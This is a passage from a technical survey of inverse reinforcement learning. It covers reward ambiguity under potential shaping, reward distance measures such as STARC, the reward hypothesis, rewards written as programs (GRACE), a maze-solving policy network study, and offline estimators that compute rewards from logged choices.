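One number per state therefore remains undetermined, or half a million numbers in the warehouse. The ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing else changes, because shaping does not alter how a reward function ranks policies. Skalse shows that a softmax agent's behaviour reveals how its reward function ranks all policies in the environment where the observer watched it. An optimal agent's behaviour reveals at most which policies are best, except in special cases.

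A real log is finite, so the observer also has to estimate the part of the reward that behaviour does determine. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that receive a bonus for acting unpredictably and whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. They count a mistake in the weights only to the extent that it affects the fit to the agent's behaviour.

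Econometricians usually remove the remaining ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. In Kang's example, a model of when to replace a bus engine, the known reward is the cost of a new engine. In the chain, an observer who knows that waiting has zero reward can rule out the shaped reward. Under the shaped reward, waiting in a state with potential Φ gives a reward of 0.9Φ − Φ = −0.1Φ, which is zero only if Φ is zero.

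The observer cannot tell from the log whether it is right to assume that waiting carries no penalty. If waiting does carry a penalty, the observer will infer a shaped version of the true reward, which fits the log just as well.

Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, not the action. Kang gives the condition on the dynamics under which this assumption leaves only an additive constant undetermined. The condition holds, for example, if moves always succeed, the agent can wait in any state, and a chain of moves connects all the states. Shaping would then add different amounts for waiting in a state and for moving to a neighbour, unless the two states had equal potentials.

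### Why a reward that fits can fail elsewhere

The shaped and original rewards can predict different behaviour once the environment changes. Suppose the agent at A can also leave by an exit that gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. While the path to B is open, the exit is slightly better than going to C under both reward functions, at 1 compared with 0.9.

Suppose the observer records rewards for actions, so the shaped reward gives 4.5 for "set out for B". If someone then blocks the path, setting out leaves the agent at A. Under R this is worth nothing, so the agent should take the exit. Under the shaped reward, each failed attempt still earns 4.5, and trying for ever is worth 45.

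Recording rewards for transitions solves this problem, because the agent then earns the 4.5 only if it reaches B. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping in this form preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. But rewards for transitions add another ambiguity. As with the wet-floor rewards in the warehouse, an observer can raise the reward for one outcome of an action and lower it for another without changing how well the rewards fit the behaviour.

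Skalse illustrates this with a grid that wraps around at the edges. The floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other three directions work the same way. The numbers here are slightly different from those in the thesis:

| Where the agent actually moves | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
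| Up and right | 1 | 5 |
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Down and right | 1 | −1 |
| Straight up or straight down | 0 | 0 |
| Up and left | −1 | −5 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Down and left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under either reward, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so no amount of behaviour on this floor can show which reward the agent has. If the floor dries and every move succeeds, the agent will go right under the first reward and left under the second.

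Skalse proves that if the dynamics change even slightly, for just one action in one state, the feasible set contains pairs of reward functions that rank policies in almost exactly opposite ways in the new environment. This is a worst case, as with a wrong discount factor, and when the change is slight it depends on large rewards that almost cancel out.

Changing the discount factor has the same effect. If the agent in the chain starts to discount at 0.8, going from A to C is worth 0.8 under R and 4.5 − 0.8 × 4 = 1.3 under the shaped reward. The exit is still worth 1, so the agent would leave under R but go to B under the shaped reward.

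### Watching the agent under several dynamics

An observer can also use these failures to narrow the feasible set. Someone who sees the agent go right on a dry floor can reject the second grid reward, even though it fitted the agent's behaviour on the slippery one. In general, each set of observations has its own feasible set, and only the reward functions that belong to every feasible set remain. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses this rule to combine any kinds of evidence about a reward, including people's comparisons of trajectories.

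In the chain, observing the agent in a second environment can narrow down the candidate reward functions. Suppose the observer assigns rewards to actions and considers every candidate made by changing Φ(B). When the path is open, all these candidates give a softmax agent the same choice probabilities. When the path is blocked, a higher Φ(B) makes each failed attempt more rewarding, so the probability of taking the exit is different under each candidate, and only one can match the agent's behaviour.

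To combine the evidence in this way, the observer has to assume that the agent's reward function stayed the same when the dynamics changed. Some ambiguity remains however many environments the observer sees. Adding a constant to every reward never affects behaviour if rewards continue forever, and multiplying every reward by a positive constant never changes what an optimal agent does. An observer with a fixed log can use only the changes in dynamics that the log contains, while one who can choose new situations can look for the most revealing ones.

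### What to report when many rewards fit

According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treat it as the true reward. No algorithm can list the whole set instead, because it contains infinitely many reward functions. The set can also be very sensitive to behaviour in rare states.

Lazzati and colleagues show this with an agent that meets one of many states and chooses once between two actions. The observer knows that the first action gives the same reward, θ, in every state, and that the second gives 0. If the agent takes the first action everywhere, θ can be anything from 0 up to the maximum of 1. If it takes the second action in even one state, θ must be 0 for the agent to be optimal. To know which case applies, the observer has to see the agent act in every state, which is impractical with millions of states.

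They therefore propose to score how compatible each reward function is with the behaviour, instead of sorting reward functions into those that fit and those that do not. The score is the agent's shortfall under that reward function:

score(R) = max J(π′, R) − J(π, R)

A score of 0 means the agent is optimal under R. In the previous example, with a million equally likely states and one exception, θ = 1 scores one millionth, so a rare deviation barely raises the score.

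In another of their examples, a person chooses a muffin over a cake or a bowl of soup. One candidate reward function assigns 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. A second assigns 1 to the cake and 0 to both the muffin and the soup. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so neither is in the feasible set, but the first scores 0.01 and the second scores 1. A third candidate, which swaps the first's values for cake and soup, also scores 0.01, because the person's choice is no evidence of how they would choose between cake and soup.

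The score has weaknesses for ranking candidates. The zero reward always gets a perfect score of 0, and dividing any reward function by 100 divides its score by 100, so candidates need a common scale. Even then, the score favours reward functions under which the agent's choices make little difference to its reward. In the fork log, if the rewards for the corner and the coin add up to 1, "corner only" scores 0.1 per fork and "coin only" scores 0.23. Valuing them equally scores 0, because an agent that is indifferent between them cannot choose wrongly when they are in different places.

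Computing the score also requires knowing the best possible return, which depends on the results of actions the agent may never have tried. In the main version of the method, the observer learns these results by exploring the environment. Lazzati and colleagues define more cautious versions of the score for an observer who has only a log of the agent's behaviour.

An observer who knows what the inferred reward is for can look for a decision that is safe under every reward function in the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli describe each use of the reward by a set of possible decisions and a loss, which measures how bad each decision would be if a given reward function were the true one. They then choose the decision whose worst loss over the feasible set is smallest.

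For example, suppose the two grid rewards are the only candidates and the observer must choose a policy for the dry floor. Going right is ideal under the first reward but loses 2 per step under the second, while going left is ideal under the second but loses 2 per step under the first. Going up loses 1 per step under either, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss. The safest policy is therefore not the best one under either reward.

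The worst-case loss of the safest decision also measures how far the evidence falls short of what the use requires. In this example the loss is 1 per step, which may be too much. If the observer had to choose a policy for the slippery floor instead, the loss would be 0, because both rewards favour going right there. When the use is only to report a reward function, Lazzati and Metelli find that the safest choice may even lie outside the feasible set.

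Planning for the worst case makes sense if the observer has no view about which reward functions in the set are more likely. A Bayesian observer, who starts with a probability for each reward function, could minimise the expected loss instead. But more data of the same kind would not correct bad starting probabilities because, as Skalse notes, evidence that cannot separate two hypotheses leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

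### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Skalse proves that two reward functions conflict, however slightly they differ, unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them is indifferent between all policies. When they conflict, some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The useful question is therefore how serious the conflict can be. Comparing the reward values directly gives a poor answer, because potential shaping can make them very different without causing any conflict.

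Better measures remove the harmless differences before comparing rewards. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, is unaffected by potential shaping and positive scaling. It does not depend on the dynamics, so it treats the two grid rewards as different even on the slippery floor, where they always agree.

STARC, a family of measures developed by Skalse and colleagues, also takes the dynamics into account. It first replaces each reward function with a standard version, which is the same for all reward functions that differ only by potential shaping or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action. It then scales the standard versions to the same size and measures the distance between them. This distance is on the same 0 to 1 scale that Skalse and Abate used for wrong discount factors, where 1 means opposite rankings.

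| Pair of reward functions | Largest gap between their numbers | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| R in the chain, and its shaped version | 5 | 0 |
| R, and 10 times R | 9 | 0 |
| 0.01 times R, and −0.01 times R | 0.02 | 1 |
| The two grid rewards, on the slippery floor | 4 | 0 |
| The two grid rewards, on the dry floor | 4 | 1 |

Skalse proves that this distance limits the damage from using the wrong reward function. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another that is at least as good under the inferred reward. Their largest possible loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between its best and worst returns, lies between two fixed positive multiples of the distance. A large distance therefore always means that a serious loss is possible. These guarantees hold only for the dynamics and discount factor used to calculate the distance, so if the inferred reward is meant for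 a new environment, the distance has to be calculated for that environment.

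## What a candidate reward can be written in terms of

An observer can only propose rewards they can express. Every candidate for the fork log so far uses one number for the corner and one for the coin, because the log records where those two things were. If the agent preferred the better-lit branch, all of these candidates would be wrong, and the log would lack the information needed to find the right one. Working with the feasible set does not help, because it contains only reward functions over the states and actions the observer has chosen to describe.

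### The agent, its actions and the state

IRL starts from a log already divided into what the agent saw and what it did. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) studies an observer that has only raw observations and must first work out which part of the scene is an agent. The paper proposes using one trained agent as a template for recognising another.

The test used a 15 × 15 grid. The template agent had learned to collect food, and the agent to be recognised had learned to reach the lower-left edge. The observing system had access to positions but not to the agents' actions. For each possible action, it predicted the next state and estimated how much an agent would value that state. It converted these values into action probabilities with a softmax and used them to weight the average of its predictions. Training then adjusted the system until this average matched the actual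 next state, with a penalty for moving far from the template.

Kuhn and colleagues also put a randomly moving decoy on the grid. After 35 episodes, the system played the edge game far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the agent it had watched, so it had evidently modelled the agent rather than the decoy. It recovered action values, not a reward function. The test also had only one real agent, a fully visible grid and a template that the researchers chose for its similar structure. An observer with a log of labelled actions doesn't have to work out which object is the agent.

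What the reward is a function of depends on what counts as an action. For a language model, an action can be a single token or a whole completion. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) treats each token as an action and proves that ordinary fine-tuning on example answers is equivalent to a form of IRL. A model fine-tuned this way therefore implicitly contains a reward for every token.

Token rewards bring back the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, because every partial answer is a state. As in the chain from A to B to C, shaping can move credit from one step to another without changing which answers are best. An observer who treats the whole answer as one action avoids this but cannot tell which part of it earned the reward. *Beyond Imitation* keeps the token rewards and makes them meaningful by measuring them against a chosen baseline.

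### Finding features

Researchers usually choose features by hand, as they did with the 24 features for the helicopter. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) automate part of this work for simulated physics. A raw simulation log lists the position of every object at every moment, but a goal is more likely to be stated in terms of events, such as a ball rolling over an obstacle.

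Memery and Subr start with a list of event names from a person or a language model. For each name, a language model writes and revises a short program that detects the event. A program scores well if physically similar simulations produce similar patterns of events and it detects something the existing programs miss. Long or slow programs lose points.

A language model then uses the detected events to write reward programs for goals stated in English. The goals are given, so this is not IRL, but an observer could use the same detectors as features for a behaviour record. These features would still cover only the events on the list of names.

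### Rewards that depend on the present and rewards that depend on history

Most IRL methods assume that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

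They describe a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives a probability to each of several histories. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
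| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step t before A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 |

The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee that each history has a utility, u, and that the better lottery is the one with the higher expected utility. The reward for a step can then be defined as the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it. But this reward may depend on everything that happened earlier.

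The fifth axiom removes the dependence on the past. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for each step such that

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t · h means step t followed by history h. Applying the equation repeatedly gives a discounted sum of rewards. The discount can differ from step to step, so the usual constant discount factor is a special case.

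Some simple goals break the fifth axiom. Suppose the warehouse robot makes two trips, each through the north or the south aisle, and the goal is to use a different aisle each time. Which aisle is better on the second trip then depends on which one the robot used on the first. Under the fifth axiom, the first trip can weaken a preference about the second but cannot reverse it, because γ(t) is never negative. No pair of rewards for the two aisles can express this goal. If the reward for north is at least as high as the reward for south, going north twice is at least as good as going north and then south. Bowling and colleagues analyse a goal of the same form, in which an agent should take different actions in two states.

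The observer can fix this by adding the previous aisle to the state. Adding history also changes how consistent the agent appears. Suppose the choices at the ten separated forks came in this order: corner, corner, coin, corner, corner, coin, corner, corner, coin, corner. The agent looks erratic if the state is only the current fork, choosing the corner 70% of the time. If the state includes its last two choices at separated forks, the agent always takes the coin after two corners. Ten choices are too few to show which description is right, but a long log with this pattern would be strong evidence for the second.

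Adding history to the state doesn't help with every goal. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a fixed limit can break the independence and continuity axioms. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single reward can rank all policies correctly for several objectives only if they are combined as a fixed weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, this excludes a robot that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. It also excludes one that maximises whichever objective is going worst.

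Skalse and Abate identify two other kinds of goal that a reward of this form usually cannot express. One is caution about the total return, such as preferring a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The other is a goal that depends on what the agent could have done, such as always being able to return to the starting point.

An observer may not notice that an agent has such a goal. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that always takes the same action in a given state is optimal under some ordinary reward function, such as one that rewards the agent only for taking those actions. The inferred reward can therefore fit the log perfectly and still rank other policies wrongly.

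### Weighted sums, neural networks, formulas and programs

Once the observer has chosen the states, actions and features, they still have to choose a form for the reward:

| Form | What it can express | How readable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | Fixed trade-offs between the measured features | One number per feature, but the numbers can mislead when features overlap |
| Neural network | Almost any function, including functions of raw images | Very hard to read |
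| Symbolic formula | Combinations of arithmetic and standard mathematical functions | Short, but sometimes strange |
| Program | Conditions, counting and several steps of logic | Readable line by line, though the goal may still be unclear |

A weighted sum assumes that each feature's value does not depend on the others. This assumption affected the earlier comparison, in which the shared forks strongly favoured "corner 1, coin 0.58" over "corner only". Another candidate gives 1 for a corner, nothing for a coin alone, and a bonus of 2.7 for finding both on the same branch. With β = 0.85, it also predicts 70% at the separated forks and 96% at the shared ones. The shared forks are therefore evidence that the agent values a coin when it comes with a corner. They are evidence that it values a coin alone only if the reward is assumed to be additive.

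Neural networks avoid this restriction, but the rewards they represent are harder to read. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* describes an attempt to get flexible rewards that people can read, by searching for a short formula that fits a table of states and their rewards. The method needs examples of rewards, so it can't be applied directly to a behaviour record, but the results show what can go wrong with formulas.

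In a simple navigation task, the true reward was the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, and the search recovered it. In a harder version, the reward was the exponential of that quantity. With the agent at (x₀, x₁) and the goal at (x₂, x₃), the search returned

0.1 × exp(cos(x₀ − x₂) + cos(x₁ − x₃))

Both cosines in this formula peak at the goal, so it behaves sensibly nearby. But cosines repeat, so a point about 6.3 units to one side of the goal would have the same reward as the goal. Agents still learned to navigate more efficiently with this formula than with the true reward, perhaps because it rises more smoothly near the goal. A neural network that fitted the same small sample well failed to capture the true reward at all.

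### GRACE: rewards written as programs

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a language model to write candidate rewards as Python programs. The name stands for "Generating Rewards As CodE". The method has three stages:

1. The language model sees some expert demonstrations and writes an initial set of programs. Each program takes a state and returns a number, which should be high for states the expert reaches and low for states from a randomly acting agent.
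2. The researchers score each program on how well it separates the two groups. The language model then receives one of the better programs, along with examples that it scored wrongly, and rewrites it. The best programs survive to the next round.
3. If necessary, a new agent trains on the best program. Its behaviour provides further negative examples, and the search starts again.

The third stage requires access to the environment, which an observer with a fixed log does not have. Sapora and colleagues skipped it when inferring rewards for BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, and for the clock app on Android phones. They still needed negative examples, which came from a random agent in BabyAI and from people using other apps on Android.

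With eight expert demonstrations per BabyAI task, the programs perfectly separated expert states from random states on examples not used in the search. The researchers then trained new agents on the programs. For comparison, they trained agents on the true reward and with GAIL, an imitation method that uses a neural network to tell expert behaviour from the learner's. The table gives the success rates for some tasks.

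| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open a door in a given location | 39% | 100% | 40% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Swap two balls between rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Many tasks with a single reward program | 95% | 92% | 31% |

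Agents' success rate depends partly on how easy the reward is to learn from, so a high rate does not prove that the program matches the true reward. On the task with the door in a given location, agents did much better with GRACE than with the true reward. They receive the true reward only for success, while the programs can also reward progress, which makes learning easier.

Sapora and colleagues also tested GRACE on simulated robots that learn to move, this time using the third stage. One version reached an average return of 2,143 with a one-legged hopper, compared with 2,212 for an agent trained on the true reward. It did less well with a two-legged walker, reaching 2,072 compared with the other agent's 2,675.

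Some programs were wrong in ways that the demonstrations did not reveal. For the task with two doors, GRACE often wrote a reward that ignored the order in which the agent should open them. For the task of swapping two balls, some programs rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. A random agent is unlikely to open both doors in the wrong order or to move both balls, so random behaviour provides few examples that could expose these mistakes. Sapora and colleagues say that adding a relevant negative example easily fixes them.

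People can at least look for such mistakes in a program. The reward for setting a phone timer gives 0.2 for opening the Timer tab, up to 0.7 for entering the first digits correctly, and 100 for the complete time. A reader can see that it gives the full 100 even if nobody starts the timer. The program for the hopper is much less informative. It rewards negative values of features 0 and 1 and positive values of feature 5, and penalises large values of several others. A reader can follow the arithmetic, but it shows only how expert states differ from a learner's, not what the hopper is trying to do.

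Programs also work poorly with raw images. A reward for "navigate to the cat" requires a way to recognise cats, which is hard to write as explicit rules. Sapora and colleagues suggest letting the program call a trained image classifier, which would keep the logic readable but leave the classifier opaque.

### The maze study

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyses a much larger version of the fork log. The agent was a neural network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. The researchers wanted to use the maze's layout to predict which it would do.

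They logged 10,000 runs, each in a different maze. In many mazes the cheese was on the way to the corner, so going to the cheese revealed nothing about the agent's preferences. After removing these and the mazes where the cheese was in its usual training area, they had 5,239 runs with a real choice. Each of these mazes had a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separated.

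The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. To improve on this, the researchers used logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of an outcome from a weighted sum of features:

ln(P(cheese) / P(no cheese)) = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

This has the same form as the softmax choice rule for two options. The right-hand side takes the place of β times the difference in value between going for the cheese and not going for it. A negative weight on a distance means the cheese becomes less attractive as that distance grows.

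The researchers tried 11 features. Ten were distances between landmarks in the maze, measured either in steps along the corridors or in a straight line through the walls. The eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left of the grid. Tested one at a time, six features beat the 71.4% baseline, and all six had negative weights. The table shows how their weights changed when the researchers combined them.

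| Distance | Accuracy alone | Weight with all six | Weight with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right 5 × 5 area, straight line | 77.5% | +0.282 | Not used |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | −2.522 | −1.405 |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 76.1% | −0.523 | −0.516 |
| Cheese to decision square, steps | 75.4% | −1.200 | −0.577 |
| Cheese to top-right 5 × 5 area, steps | 73.5% | −0.003 | Not used |
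| Cheese to top-right square, steps | 73.2% | +1.142 | Not used |
| Accuracy of the combined prediction | | 84.1% | 82.4% |

### Correlated features and changing signs

Two of the weights became positive in the six-feature model. Taken literally, these signs would mean that the agent is more likely to fetch the cheese when it is further from the corner by one measure, and less likely when it is further by another.

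The more plausible explanation is that the features are correlated. When the cheese is far from the top-right square, it is almost always far from the top-right area too. If two features were exactly equal, weights of −3 and +1 would give the same predictions as −1 and −1, because only their sum would matter. When features are nearly equal, small chance variations in the data determine how the regression divides the weight between them.

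The variance inflation factor measures this problem. It is how many times larger a weight's variance is because its feature overlaps with others, and values above 4 are a common warning sign. The factor was about 108 for the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the corner area.

The same difficulty had arisen in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a post that preceded the paper. It reported a four-feature model with 83.3% accuracy, in which one weight implied that the agent was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was further from the corner. The researchers had expected the opposite, and found it when they tested that feature alone. After a reader warned them about correlated features, they ran the larger analysis and concluded that the unexpected effect was a statistical artefact.

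Peli Grietzer, who did the statistical work, looked for features that predicted well alone and kept the same sign when combined with others. Over 2,000 random divisions of the data, only three passed: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square. Together they gave 82.4% accuracy, most of the improvement achieved with all six.

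The other features may still affect the agent. Adding almost any fourth feature raised the accuracy, but the new feature often had the opposite sign from when it was tested alone, and the gains were not additive when several were included. Grietzer therefore chose not to interpret them.

### Why straight-line distance matters

A natural candidate for this agent is a reward function that gives a fixed reward for reaching the cheese and another for reaching the corner, with a constant discount factor. Under this candidate, the walls affect the agent only by changing the number of steps it has to take. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 for reaching cheese ten steps away is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, whether the cheese is at the end of a long corridor or just behind a wall.

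If the agent is more likely to go for the cheese behind the wall even though all the step counts are the same, no choice of the two rewards and the discount factor can explain the difference. The network's input is an image of the whole maze, so its behaviour could depend on how close the cheese looks in that image.

But the evidence for this effect is weak. The number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese were strongly correlated (0.886). Removing the straight-line distance from the three-feature model lowered its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, removing it made no difference. Mini and colleagues also examined 13 networks, including the original, that had trained with the cheese in corner areas of different sizes. The weight on the straight-line distance was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive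 in one.

The form of the regression is also a problem, because it assumes that the log-odds change linearly with the number of steps, whereas the candidate predicts that value falls exponentially. A feature closely correlated with steps could account for some of the resulting error, even if it doesn't affect the agent.

The effect of the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner is stronger evidence against the simple candidate. Under that candidate, there is no reason for this distance to matter once the step counts are fixed. Yet removing it lowered the accuracy to 75.9%, and its weight was negative in all 13 networks.

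Grietzer was confident that this distance and the number of steps to the cheese both influence the agent, but only weakly believed that the straight-line distance to the cheese does. He called the statistical procedure non-rigorous. Part of his confidence came from tests on hand-edited mazes, which an observer with only the log could not have run. When the researchers lengthened the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the agent reliably became less likely to head for the cheese. Edits that changed the straight-line distance to the cheese instead were harder to make and gave mixed results.

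### A different reward for the same agent

Grietzer suggested that the agent may be easier to describe as a coalition of simple habits, whose influence depends on the situation, than as an agent that maximises a reward. One habit would draw it to nearby cheese and another to the corner. But he also proposed a reward function that might explain the two stronger effects:

- On every turn, the agent receives more reward the closer it is to the top-right corner.
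- Reaching the cheese adds a fixed amount.
- The agent discounts later rewards.
- The agent does not know that reaching the cheese ends the run.

Under this reward, the agent loses little by fetching cheese near the corner, because it stays close to the corner while doing so. Fetching cheese far from the corner means many turns of lower reward, and a longer path delays the reward for the cheese. The last assumption matters because an agent that expected the run to end would also count the loss of all later rewards for being near the corner.

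Grietzer doubted that this reward would predict the runs well, but had not tested it. This example shows that the regression is evidence against rewards that depend only on reaching the cheese or the corner, but does not rule out rewards with a feature for closeness to the corner.

The regression also uses only one outcome per maze, so it cannot show whether the agent has a single complicated reward function or priorities that change as it moves. To tell which, the observer would have to compare the agent's choices at several places in the same maze.

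## Computing candidate rewards from logged data alone

After choosing the states, the actions and a form for the reward, an observer still has to estimate the reward's parameters. In the oldest methods, the observer proposes a reward, works out how an agent would behave under it, and compares that behaviour with the log. This requires a simulator or a model of the dynamics. An observer who has neither can instead infer action values from how often the agent chose each action, then compute rewards from those values.

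### Feature matching and maximum-entropy IRL

Abbeel and Ng introduced feature matching in 2004. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's return depends only on its feature counts, the discounted totals of each feature. When the warehouse robot is three moves from delivering its box, it takes two ordinary steps and then delivers it. Its counts are 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for ordinary steps and 0.81 for deliveries, and its return is −1 × 1.9 + 10 × 0.81 = 6.2. Another policy with the same counts would have the same return whatever the weights. Abbeel and Ng therefore searched for policies whose counts match the expert's.

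Many patterns of behaviour can match the same counts. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random one, which gives maximum-entropy IRL its name. When moves always succeed, this makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The observer fits the weights by repeatedly adjusting each one in proportion to

observed feature count − expected feature count under the current weights

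If the robot delivers more boxes than the current reward predicts, the weight on deliveries goes up.

The second term takes a lot of computation because the observer has to find the best policy for the current weights, work out where that policy leads, and repeat both steps after every adjustment. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this loop as a major bottleneck in IRL. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) replaces the simulator with a model of the dynamics learned from logged transitions, but keeps the loop.

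Adversarial IRL, introduced by Fu and colleagues in 2017, also uses a loop. It trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's transitions from a learner's, and rewards the learner for transitions that the classifier misclassifies as the agent's. Kang shows that if this training succeeds completely and an action taken in a given state always has the same result, the classifier's score for an action is ln π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. An observer can estimate this score from the logged data without training a learner.

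### From choice frequencies to rewards

The following derivation is for a softmax agent with β = 1, whose values include the random shocks or the bonus for unpredictability. For this agent, V(s) is the logarithm of the denominator in the softmax formula. Kang sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The choice frequencies therefore fix every action value in a state once V(s) is known.
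2. Suppose one action, the anchor, has a reward of 0 in every state. Its value then comes entirely from the future, so Q(s, anchor) = γE[V(s′) | s, anchor]. Combining this with the first step gives V(s) = γE[V(s′) | s, anchor] − ln π(anchor | s).
3. The reward for any action is its value minus the value of what follows: r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′) | s, a].

The equation for V has exactly one bounded solution. The equation is the same as that for an agent that always takes the anchor and earns −ln π(anchor | s) each time. This reward is large in states where the real agent rarely takes the anchor because it has better options.

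The simplest case has one state and two actions. If γ = 0.9 and the agent takes the anchor 25% of the time, then V = 0.9V − ln 0.25, so V = 1.386 / 0.1 ≈ 13.86. The other action has a value of 13.86 + ln 0.75 ≈ 13.58 and a reward of 13.58 − 0.9 × 13.86 ≈ 1.10. This reward is ln 3, as expected, because the agent takes the action three times as often as the anchor. About 8.2 of the 13.86 comes from reward and 5.6 from the bonus for unpredictability.

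With more than one state, choice frequencies alone can be misleading. Suppose an agent moves between a farm and a market. At the farm it waits half the time and otherwise travels to the market. At the market it waits a quarter of the time and otherwise sells its goods and returns to the farm. Waiting is the anchor, and γ is still 0.9.

| Place and action | How often | Reward if waiting is free | Reward if waiting at the market costs 1 | ln π |
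|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm: wait | 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Farm: travel | 50% | −6.24 | 2.76 | −0.69 |
| Market: wait | 25% | 0 | −1 | −1.39 |
| Market: sell and go home | 75% | 7.34 | −2.66 | −0.29 |

If waiting has a reward of 0, V is 6.93 at the farm and 13.86 at the market. The agent travels as often as it waits, even though travelling has a reward of −6.24, because being at the market is worth more.

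### What the anchor contributes

All three reward columns in the table produce exactly the same choices. The observer uses the anchor to pick one, but cannot tell from the log whether it is right. If the reward for waiting at the market is actually −1, an observer who assumes it is 0 will infer that the agent dislikes travelling and likes selling, when the opposite is true. An error of 1 in the anchor's reward changes the inferred reward for travelling by 9, because an agent that kept waiting at the market would receive −1 at every step, which lowers the value of being there by 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the reward for waiting were −1 in both places, every reward would fall by 1, which is harmless when rewards continue forever.

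The observer can compare policies without an anchor. The last column uses ln π as the reward, which makes V zero everywhere. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that this reward gives the correct difference in return between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Starting from the farm, the return from always travelling and selling is 1.92 higher than the return from always waiting under all three columns.

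The agreement ends when the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.8, always waiting is better by 1.02 if waiting is free. Always travelling and selling is better by 1.75 if waiting at the market costs 1, and by 0.90 if the reward is ln π. An observer who wants to predict the effect of such a change has to know the anchor's reward from another source.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) allows the observer to fix the average reward in each state instead of using a single action as the anchor. This helps if a second set of records shows outcomes but not actions, because the observer can estimate the average from those outcomes.

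### Estimating values from single transitions

At the farm and the market, each action always has the same result. When an action's results vary, the observer has to estimate the average future value, E[V(s′) | s, a], from transitions that each show only one result.

Choosing the values that minimise the squared gap between the two sides of the equation for V, transition by transition, gives biased answers. This is known as the double-sampling problem. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. With γ = 0.9, its average future value is 4.5, but each logged transition gives either 0 or 9. The squared gap is therefore 4.5² = 20.25 even when every value is correct, and an algorithm can reduce it by wrongly moving the two states' values closer together. More data does not remove the bias. Two independent results from the same state and action would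 remove it, but a log rarely contains them.

The 2025 method, called GenPQR, avoids the bias by using regression to predict averages. It first trains a classifier to predict the agent's actions, which gives ln π. It then fits a function F that satisfies

F(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + γE[F(s′, anchor) | s, a]

by running the regression repeatedly, each time using the previous fit on the right-hand side. With an anchor reward of 0, the reward for an action is F(s, a) − F(s, anchor). In the one-state example this is −12.76 + 13.86 = 1.10, as before.

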